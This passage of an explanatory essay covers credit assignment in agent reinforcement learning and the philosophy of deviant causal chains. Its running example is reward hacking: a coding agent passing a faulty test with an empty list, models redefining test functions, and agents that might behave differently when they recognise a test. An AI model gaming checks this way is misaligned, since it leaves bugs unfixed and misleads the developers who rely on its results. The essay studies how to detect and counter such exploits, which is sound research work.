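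G = V(s₀) + the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

G is the total reward, V(s₀) is the total reward expected from the starting situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A is the advantage of the agent's action, which the paper calls skill. B is luck, the value of the situation that followed minus the average value of the situations that could have followed.

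We can apply this to the coding agent if we ignore γ and treat both the bug's difficulty and the test result as nature's moves.

| Attempt | Expected at the start | Skill: choice of method | Luck: difficulty of the bug | Luck: test result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes on an easy bug | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 1 |
| B passes on an easy bug | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.20 | +0.50 | 1 |
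| B fails on a hard bug | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

The first two attempts earn the same reward, but the hasty patch gets −0.15 for skill because it was the worse choice on average. An agent with access to these numbers could learn from the skill column alone.

In practice the agent has to estimate the skill and luck terms. Pan and Schölkopf fit all the terms to recorded attempts, requiring skill to average to zero over the policy's choices and luck to average to zero over everything that could have happened next. The constraint on luck is hard to apply because the agent saw only what did happen, so they train another model to represent the possible outcomes. Errors in that model can cause luck to be counted as skill, or the reverse.

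### Replaying an attempt with different actions

An environment that can return to an earlier state allows a more direct comparison. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay a recorded attempt with some of its actions replaced by fresh choices from the same policy. The replay reuses the original chance events until it departs from the original course, so the effects of those events cancel when the method compares the two rewards. After that point, the simulator draws new chance events, whose effects do not cancel.

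Some actions matter only in combination, such as picking up a key and later using it to open a door. The method therefore replaces different sets of actions and credits each action with a weighted average of the differences it makes. This average is called the Shapley value, after a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, picking up the key received about as much credit as opening the door five steps later.

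Li and colleagues also tested whether better credit assignment speeds up learning. In one artificial 100-step task, the first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, and on the other, a coin flip does. Without added noise, several older methods matched or outperformed the new one. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method did best, and both REINFORCE and PPO failed.

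In another task, only the first of 100 actions mattered. It changed the average final reward by 1, while the noise in each reward had a standard deviation of 10. The new method always learned the right action, whereas REINFORCE did so in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. Each episode took twice as much simulation because it included a replay as well as the original attempt, but the method needed only about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, so it used about half as much simulation in total.

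These tasks favour the method because nearly all of the agent's actions are irrelevant and the noise is large. On a task where every action mattered, Li and colleagues used 16 replays per attempt, and the method learned from fewer episodes than the others but did not reduce the total amount of simulation. All the test environments were small, and the method needs a simulator that it can reset. An agent that sends emails or places orders on a live website cannot undo its actions to see what would have happened otherwise.

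### Giving competing attempts the same luck

GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt. Normally each attempt has its own chance events, so one may fail because a database was down while another finds it working. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies paired rollouts, in which all attempts in a group share the same chance events and each new group gets new ones. Since the attempts do different things in different orders, Sakib ties each event to a particular tool, record and number of tries. Two attempts that look up the same customer for the first time then meet the same fault, whatever they did before.

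The benefit depends on the luck share, the fraction of the variance in reward that comes from the chance events:

luck share = variance due to chance events ÷ total variance.

When two attempts at a task share the same events, the variance of the difference between their rewards falls by a fraction called the luck share. To estimate it, Sakib ran an agent on 16 tasks, eight times under each of eight sets of events per task. In the experiments with tool faults, the luck share was about a third before training and about a half afterwards. The remaining variance is not all due to skill, because it includes cases where one attempt recovers from a fault and another does not.

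Grading errors can mislead GRPO when they affect each attempt separately. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are right, but the grader wrongly rejects one. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.47, and the other seven get +0.35. If each right answer independently has a 10% chance of rejection, 57% of all-correct groups contain both accepted and rejected answers. In Sakib's training runs, the figure was 55.8%. If errors instead affect the whole group at once, the grader accepts all eight attempts or rejects all eight, so every advantage is zero.

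#### When sharing luck makes the gradient noisier

Making comparisons between rewards less noisy can make the gradient noisier. In Sakib's example, an agent makes eight attempts, each time choosing with equal probability between an action that is always right and one that is always wrong. The grader rejects right answers 10% of the time. If all eight attempts share the same random grading error, instead of each having its own, the variance of the difference between two rewards falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

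Shared errors make the total update vary more than separate errors do. With separate errors, a typical group loses at most one of its successes, and the others still push the policy towards the right action. With shared errors, nine groups in ten keep all their successes and one in ten loses them all. A group's successes all push the policy in the same direction, so losing them together removes the group's whole signal.

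Pairing is more useful when successful attempts differ greatly from each other, as a language model's can. If every attempt changes the parameters in a direction unrelated to the others, Sakib's formula implies that pairing reduces the variance in every group with at least two right answers. Measurements at eight points in training showed that pairing reduced the variance by 21–30% for grading errors and by 40–63% for tool faults.

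#### The effect on learning

Sakib trained a Qwen model with two billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. The runs used either tool faults, which could affect a quarter of the calls, or a grader that rejected 10% of correct results. For each kind of luck, Sakib compared three runs with shared luck and three with separate luck. The preregistered criterion was an average lead of at least 3 percentage points over training, with a lead for every random seed.

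Both experiments missed it. With tool faults, the average lead was 3.7 points, but one of the three paired runs was 0.2 points behind. With grading errors, the average lead was 0.3 points. At the end of training, the agents trained with shared tool faults succeeded on 66.8% of test tasks with faults, compared with 61.8% for the others. The difference, 5.1 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is the average of gains of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points for the three seeds.

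Three seeds are too few to tell whether a gain of this size is reliable. Repeating one paired run on different hardware changed its average score during training by 5 points, more than the average lead in either experiment. There was also little to gain in the test with grading errors, since agents trained with separate errors reached 88.0%, compared with 89.9% for agents trained without errors.

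The problem shown in the counterexample may also have limited the benefit of pairing. With tool faults, more than half of the paired groups had identical rewards, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with about 13% of the unpaired groups. Sakib did not establish whether the lost comparisons would have been useful. Pairing is easy to try in a simulator, but so far the evidence that it reduces variance is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up learning.

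### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such adjustments for graders with a constant false-positive rate f and a constant false-negative rate n. As before, J = 1 − f − n.

The backward correction replaces the paid reward with

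(paid reward − f) ÷ J.

Suppose the grader passes 10% of wrong results (f = 0.1) and fails 20% of right ones (n = 0.2). The corrected reward is then about 1.29 for a pass and about −0.14 for a failure. With these values, the average reward is 1 for right results and 0 for wrong ones, the same as with a grader that makes no mistakes.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. It multiplies the score of each accepted attempt by n and that of each rejected attempt by n − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. On average, right results receive a weight of 0 and wrong ones a weight of −0.7, which pushes the policy away from wrong results, in the direction of the true gradient.

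Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having a second language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the second model finds 3 right answers in a sample of 15 rejected ones. About 12 of the 60 rejected answers were then probably right. If all 40 accepted answers were also right, there were 52 right answers in total, and n is 12 ÷ 52, or about 0.23.

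#### How much the corrections change

Neither formula changes the direction of the expected update, because random errors only multiply it by J. The backward correction subtracts a constant, which has no effect on average, and divides by J, which has the same effect as a larger step. The division matters if training uses a KL penalty. In the earlier example, random errors reduced the share of attempts using careful repair from 95% to 89%, and dividing by J would restore it to 95%.

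The forward correction is equivalent to using a baseline of 1 − n, here 0.8, which can make the updates noisier. If the agent uses A and B equally often, it receives an average reward of 0.415. The expected update is two standard errors from zero after about 84 attempts with that average as the baseline, compared with about 138 with 0.8.

GRPO cancels both adjustments, because subtracting the group mean removes any added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scaling. Cai and colleagues note this and omit the division from their corrected versions. Since the corrected runs also lack this division, a better score than ordinary GRPO's does not show that adjusting for the error rates caused the improvement.

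With real errors from a rule-based checker, the forward correction raised the average score over six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points in four models, compared with training on the checker's rewards alone. Cai and colleagues also planted errors with f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, then gave the algorithm wrong estimates of these rates. Setting the estimate of n anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly affected the forward version, as we would expect if n only sets a baseline. A high baseline may also help by making failures count for more than successes, which makes early lock-in less likely.

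#### Errors that depend on the response

The corrections assume that a grader's errors depend only on whether the response is right. Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains if some wrong responses are more likely to pass than others. This bias equals the covariance between the weight and the score among responses that are equally correct.

They tested one violation of this assumption with a grader that rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The average first-try score was 17.6% without a correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. But the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. A right answer was always more likely to pass than a wrong one, so the test did not include a wrong answer that the model could learn to exploit.

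Method C, which exploits a faulty test, is that kind of wrong answer. Suppose the agent makes 50 attempts with A and 50 with C. With A, 30 attempts are right and pass, and 20 are wrong and fail. All 50 attempts with C are wrong but pass. The grader therefore accepts 50 of the 70 wrong attempts, so the false-positive rate is about 0.71 and J is about 0.29. With the backward correction, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as −2.5, so A earns −0.4 on average and C earns 1. The average over all attempts is 0.3, the true success rate, but C's lead over A has grown from 0.4 to 1.4. The correction Cai and colleagues propose would therefore make the agent learn the exploit faster.

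### Why the other methods leave faults in place

The other methods also treat C's reward as earned. If the agent uses A and C equally often, its expected reward is 0.8. C always earns 1, so the formula from Pan and Schölkopf assigns it +0.2 for skill and nothing for luck. A hindsight baseline that includes the presence of the faulty test is still 0.8, so C keeps its advantage. A replay with A in place of C sometimes fails, which correctly shows that choosing C caused the reward. Li and colleagues prove that their method preserves the policy that earns the most reward, which here is to use C every time.

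Pairing does not help either, because C passes under every set of chance events. When careful repair succeeds or fails for reasons shared by the whole group, pairing removes some of the noise that had hidden C's lead. All of these methods estimate the grader's reward more precisely. If that reward is wrong, they can lead the agent to the exploit sooner.

### Randomising the quirk

When a quirk of the training environment repeatedly rewards unintended behaviour, designers can weaken its effect by varying the feature it depends on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the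 level. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made this less common.

Moving the coin in a small share of levels can be enough, because the ordinary levels do not favour either behaviour. When the coin is at the end, heading for the coin and heading for the end both earn 1, so every advantage is zero when GRPO compares attempts at such a level. When the coin is elsewhere, only heading for the coin reliably earns the reward. If designers move the coin in one level in 50, the agent will be slow to learn to head for it, but the updates that distinguish the two behaviours will all favour the coin, except when a run to the end happens to touch it.

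The same approach can work for tests. Suppose the faulty test accepts method C because it always uses the same input, for which an empty list is the right output. The grader could instead draw one of 20 inputs at random after the agent has submitted its program. If an empty list is right for only one of them, C passes by chance 5% of the time. Its average reward falls from 1 to 0.05, and careful repair, which averages 0.6, becomes the better method. Using one input for each group and drawing a new one for the next would combine this with pairing.

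Randomising reduces the average reward for an exploit, but not necessarily to zero. An agent that can fix only 2% of bugs would still do better with C at 5%. The planted "python" keyword in the arithmetic experiments likewise did serious harm when it worked 80% of the time, but almost none when it worked half the time.

The variation also has to affect what the exploit relies on. New test inputs, for example, do not stop a program from replacing the function that runs the tests. If a judge accepts an empty phrase on almost any question, changing the questions will not help either, but designers could vary the judge. The larger Qwen judge accepted empty responses 66.8% of the time on average, and the smaller one 12.6%. Choosing between them at random would give an average acceptance rate of about 40%, which could still exceed the reward for honest attempts at hard questions. Requiring both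 to accept would bring the rate to 12.6% at most, but would also reject more right answers.

### Rerunning the behaviour under fresh conditions

To help tell whether a suspicious success came from one-off luck or a fault, developers can repeat the behaviour under fresh conditions and grade each result with both the training grader and an independent check. The table shows what they might find, using made-up rates for the timing-dependent test and the moved coin.

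| Behaviour | Rewarded on reruns | Passes the independent check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair on new bugs | 60% | 60% | The method works |
| A wrong patch that passed a timing-dependent test | 10% | 0% | One-off luck |
| Method C with the same faulty test | 100% | 0% | A broken check |
| Running to the end with the coin in its usual place | 100% | 100% | Unclear |
| Running to the end with the coin moved | 5% | 5% | The earlier successes relied on a quirk |

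Each part of the diagnostic catches failures that the other misses. Method C earns its reward on every rerun, so only the independent check exposes it. The agent that runs to the end does collect the coin when the coin is there, so even a perfect grader detects no error until someone moves the coin.

Sakib's table of eight sets of events and eight attempts works well for the reruns because it shows how much the result depends on the conditions. But for method C every entry would be 1, so the rewards would have no variance and the table alone would make the method look perfectly reliable. Sakib's simulator provides the second grade by comparing the final customer and order records with the expected ones, and it stores this result separately from the reward.

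Developers who repeat a success to check whether it was lucky have to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Running an identical patch again can expose a flaky test, but it provides little evidence about whether hasty patching is a good method. To test the method, the agent has to use it on new bugs. Developers should also leave the original success out of the average, since they chose to investigate it because it succeeded. If a wrong patch passes 10% of the time and one of nine reruns passes, the reruns alone give an estimate of about 11%, while including the original pass raises it to 20%.

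The independent check must not have the same fault as the original grader. Two judges that accept the same empty phrase will agree and both be wrong. A stricter check can also make mistakes. Zhang examined programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed fewer than half of them to be wrong. Developers can therefore use disagreements between the two grades to choose which attempts to read, but not to decide which grade is right.

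## Whether a reliably repeated accident is still luck

A coding agent that passes a faulty test without fixing the bug will pass it again on every rerun, so its tenth pass in a row is not a fluke. Philosophers of action have long faced a similar problem in distinguishing results that someone brought about intentionally from results that merely happened to match what they wanted. Their proposals help separate how reliable a success is from whose plan it followed.

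### Deviant causal chains

According to the causal theory of action, people act intentionally when an intention, or a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it, causes what they do and gives the reason for it. A deviant causal chain appears to meet these conditions, but the result does not seem intentional.

Myles Brand distinguished two places where the causal chain can go wrong. One is between the mental state and the movement, which he called antecedential waywardness. Davidson's example in *Freedom to Act* is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. He gets what he wanted, but he does not let go intentionally, and Keil adds that he performs no action at all.

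Consequential waywardness, or consequential deviance, occurs after the basic action, the thing a person does directly, such as pulling a trigger. The action succeeds, but the intended result comes about in an unplanned way. The gunman whose shot stampedes the pigs is one example, and a coding agent whose patch passes because the test is faulty is another. The comparison is imperfect because we know from the story what the gunman planned, while a trained policy may have no plan.

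David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and the bullet would kill his victim, and his reasoning did not include the pigs. Davidson was unsure whether the proposal could handle every such case. A similar solution for the climber would have to specify how beliefs and desires must cause an action, and Davidson despaired of finding one. Keil defends this pessimism, but other philosophers have kept looking for a test.

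### Sensitivity to what the agent intended

One proposal requires the result to depend on what the person intended, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different result. The gunman's case fails this test, because if he had meant only to shoot the man's hat off, the noise would still have startled the pigs and the man would still have died.

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop discussed sensitivity mainly as a link between an intention and a bodily movement. The gunman passes that version of the test because his finger moved as he intended. The test therefore excludes consequential deviance only if we extend it to the final result.

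*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* examines an objection that Peacocke raised in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain and stimulates the nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. Peacocke denied that this movement was the patient's action, even though it was perfectly sensitive to the intention. He excluded the case by ruling out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. That seems too strict, because it also rules out a patient whose assistant holds two wires together to let the nerve signals pass.

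Bishop replied in 1989 that the two cases differ in feedback. People monitor and correct their movements as they go. In the assistant's case, information about the movement returns to the patient's brain, but in the neurophysiologist's case it goes to someone else. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* answers that the neurophysiologist could pass the information on to the patient, which would satisfy Bishop's condition without changing much else. Sensitivity therefore identifies many accidents, but it does not fully explain what makes a success the agent's own.

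### Match with the agent's plan

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser put more weight on the plan in their 1994 analysis of intentional action. They require the agent to follow a plan that has a reliable chance of working. The actual process must also not differ significantly from the one the agent's evidence made likely, unless the agent is exercising a reliable skill.

In one of their examples, Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall, blue ones for men from her left pocket and red ones for women from her right. She wears gloves and does not look at the slips. One slip from her left pocket is white litmus paper that turns blue when a bare hand touches it. The man who takes it ends up with a blue slip, as she planned, but through a process she had no reason to expect.

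Keil objects to plan-matching in general because every course of events departs slightly from what the agent expected. Plans also leave out most details, so an accident may not contradict any particular part of the plan. For example, the gunman did not plan the bullet's exact path.

The word "significantly" meets this objection because it excludes small deviations from the plan. A bullet that lands two centimetres to the left still kills in the planned way, but a stampede does not. Borderline cases still require judgement, but an agent that planned to repair a function and passed because the test was faulty is not one of them.

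### Control as repeatable success

When a shot looks lucky, we ask whether the person could do it again. The control account makes this question precise by defining an agent's control over a result as the rate at which it succeeds when acting on the same plan across a suitable set of circumstances. The set must be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the rate, and we must specify what varies across it, such as the wind or the distance to the target.

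A particular success is then non-deviant if the agent normally does about this well in such circumstances, the route it took usually leads to this result, and the plan was among the causes. The gunman's success does not meet the second condition, because shots that miss by a wide margin rarely kill anyone.

Treating reliable success as control may count too much as control. Mele and Moser describe a player who wins money unless he rolls a double six. He succeeds 35 times in 36, but they deny that he wins intentionally, because he has no influence over how the dice land. A defender of the control account can reply that skilled people also rely on processes they cannot adjust. A basketball player who makes 92% of free throws may miss one despite doing everything possible. If reliability is enough for the basketball player, it should be enough for the dice player too.

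Another difficulty is that the success rate depends on which circumstances we consider. A gunman who lives beside a permanent herd of pigs can kill reliably there and nowhere else. The control account therefore defines control as a profile of success rates across circumstances instead of a single number. To judge a particular success, we start from the actual circumstances and ask how they might have varied. A strange route to success can therefore be non-deviant wherever it works reliably.

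Everyday judgements also seem to follow reliability to some extent. In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people call an action intentional when the agent's desire was a strong cause of the outcome, and that the desire seems a weak cause when the outcome is left to chance. But a desire can be a strong cause of an outcome and still bring it about in a way the agent didn't plan. If the pigs are always there, the gunman's desire leads to a death every time, even if he has never noticed them.

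We can avoid this confusion by stating what the success rate measures. The gunman who has never noticed the pigs has a high degree of control if we count how often he achieves his goal, but very little if we count how often his whole plan succeeds, which includes hitting the victim with a bullet.

### One exploit before and after training

Method C returns an empty list, which passes the faulty test. Suppose the agent first did this by accident, when it was trying to pass the tests by repairing the function but left in a placeholder that returned an empty list. At this stage, it makes this mistake in one attempt in a hundred.

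This success is accidental on all three tests:

- **Sensitivity:** If the agent had wanted the test to keep failing for now and had left in the same placeholder, the test would still have passed.
- **Plan-matching:** The agent planned to repair the function, and a fault in the test was no part of that plan.
- **Control:** Forgotten placeholders usually make tests fail, and the agent rarely leaves in this one.

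Whether the agent controlled its success depends on whether we start from the attempted repair or the finished patch. Given the finished patch, success was certain, because the faulty test accepts an empty list every time. It was an accident that an agent trying to repair the function submitted that patch.

Suppose training raises the use of method C from 1% to 99% of attempts. The agent then passes the faulty test reliably, so it largely controls whether it passes, but it has almost no control over whether it fixes the bug.

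Rewarding the first pass cannot make it intentional in retrospect. Keil argues that only attitudes formed beforehand count towards whether an act was intentional, so people who accept an unexpected route afterwards have only rationalised it. Similarly, training can change later attempts but not the plan behind the first one.

Later successes may follow a new plan. If the gunman notices what happened and fires the next day to frighten the pigs, the death no longer deviates from his plan. Keil makes a similar point about a single attempt, which is no longer deviant if the agent works the unexpected event into the plan. But an instructor trying to teach the gunman to aim would still count the shot as a miss.

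The designers planned for the agent to fix the bug, so the trained exploit also departs from their plan, whether or not the agent is following a plan of its own. Calling the exploit a lucky success means judging it against the designers' plan, so the label still applies when chance no longer plays any part in the result.

### Whether the agent has a plan

Repetition alone doesn't show that the agent plans to exploit the test, because a policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely whether or not the model represents why they were rewarded. To have a plan, the agent would need an internal state that represents a way to pass the test and guides its actions. Bishop's theory treats agents as functional systems whose internal states cause and rationalise their behaviour, so on a view like his we can at least ask whether a computer program has such a state.

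The trained agent might have a habit of returning an empty list, a plan to use the fault, or a mistaken belief that an empty list is the correct repair. Keil mentions a related kind of deviance in which one of the agent's assumptions is wrong, as when someone reaches a goal by mistaking one person for another. Developers could try to distinguish the habit, the plan and the mistaken belief by changing the situation before any further training.

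| Change | Habit | Plan to use the fault | Mistaken repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer explains that an empty list does not fix the bug, but the test still accepts it | Still returns an empty list | Still returns an empty list | Tries another repair |
| The faulty test now accepts the number 0 instead, and the agent can read the test | Still returns an empty list | Returns 0 | Has no reason to return 0 |

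These predictions assume that the agent understands the explanation and is trying to pass the test. Even then, a model trained on many kinds of faulty tests might have learned a broad habit of returning whatever a test appears to accept, which would be hard to distinguish from a plan in these two situations. Further changes, such as telling the agent to leave the test failing or using a fault that takes several unfamiliar steps to exploit, would help distinguish them.

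The model that kept replacing its test function even when the prompt gave the function a new name had apparently learned more than a fixed string of text. But a habit of redefining whatever function the prompt named would have the same effect. The model that answered nearly every question with the same opening phrase never had to adapt, so its success is even weaker evidence of a plan.

Written reasoning can also help show that the agent used the fault deliberately, if it describes the fault before using it. But the models trained on loan decisions rarely mentioned the attribute that determined their answers, so the absence of a stated plan is weak evidence that the agent had none. A stated plan is better evidence if editing it changes what the agent does next.

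If an agent trained on outcomes always planned to get the reward by any means, no route to the reward could deviate from its plan. Keil calls intentions of this kind "stoic" and doubts that they exist, because they would erase the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. A high success rate on a single route is also not enough to establish such a plan, because it does not show that the agent would switch routes if that one closed and another opened.

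### What an outcome reward measures

Suppose careful repair fixes a bug in 60% of attempts and never benefits from a faulty test. Another method fixes the bug in 20% of attempts and passes because of a faulty test in another 40%. Both earn an average reward of 0.6, so the expected update favours neither method. The average outcome reward reflects how often a method passes in the training environment, whether or not it passes by the intended route.

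Under the control account, the average reward is a success rate where the goal is the reward and the set of circumstances is the training environment. It leaves out the condition about the plan. It is also only one success rate from the profile, and the rate may be very different in another environment.

The opposing view is that, with enough varied testing, the methods that are reliably rewarded will be the ones that succeed by the intended route. If developers replace the faulty test, method A still succeeds 60% of the time, while the other method drops to 20%. Each further change can expose another shortcut, until only methods that do the task still succeed everywhere. Designers also rarely care about every detail of the route. They would welcome a repair nobody had thought of if it fixed the bug under all the conditions that mattered.

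This argument is good, but it depends on the same conditions as randomising a quirk. The variation must break the unintended routes and leave the intended one working, and the grader must not have the same fault in every environment.

The tests must also be numerous and resemble the conditions of later use. Suppose an agent fails only when its shortcut breaks down, which happens in 1% of circumstances. Developers would need 299 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 3,000 if the shortcut broke down in one case in a thousand. If the agent also fails for ordinary reasons, developers need to study it more closely to tell which failures come from the shortcut. Running more tests will not help if they never include the circumstances in which the shortcut breaks down, or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

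Sometimes the task includes how the agent reaches a result. Designers may want valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, or may forbid the agent from editing the test files even when its patch works. Two attempts can then have the same outcome in every environment although only one is acceptable, so developers have to examine the steps the agent took.
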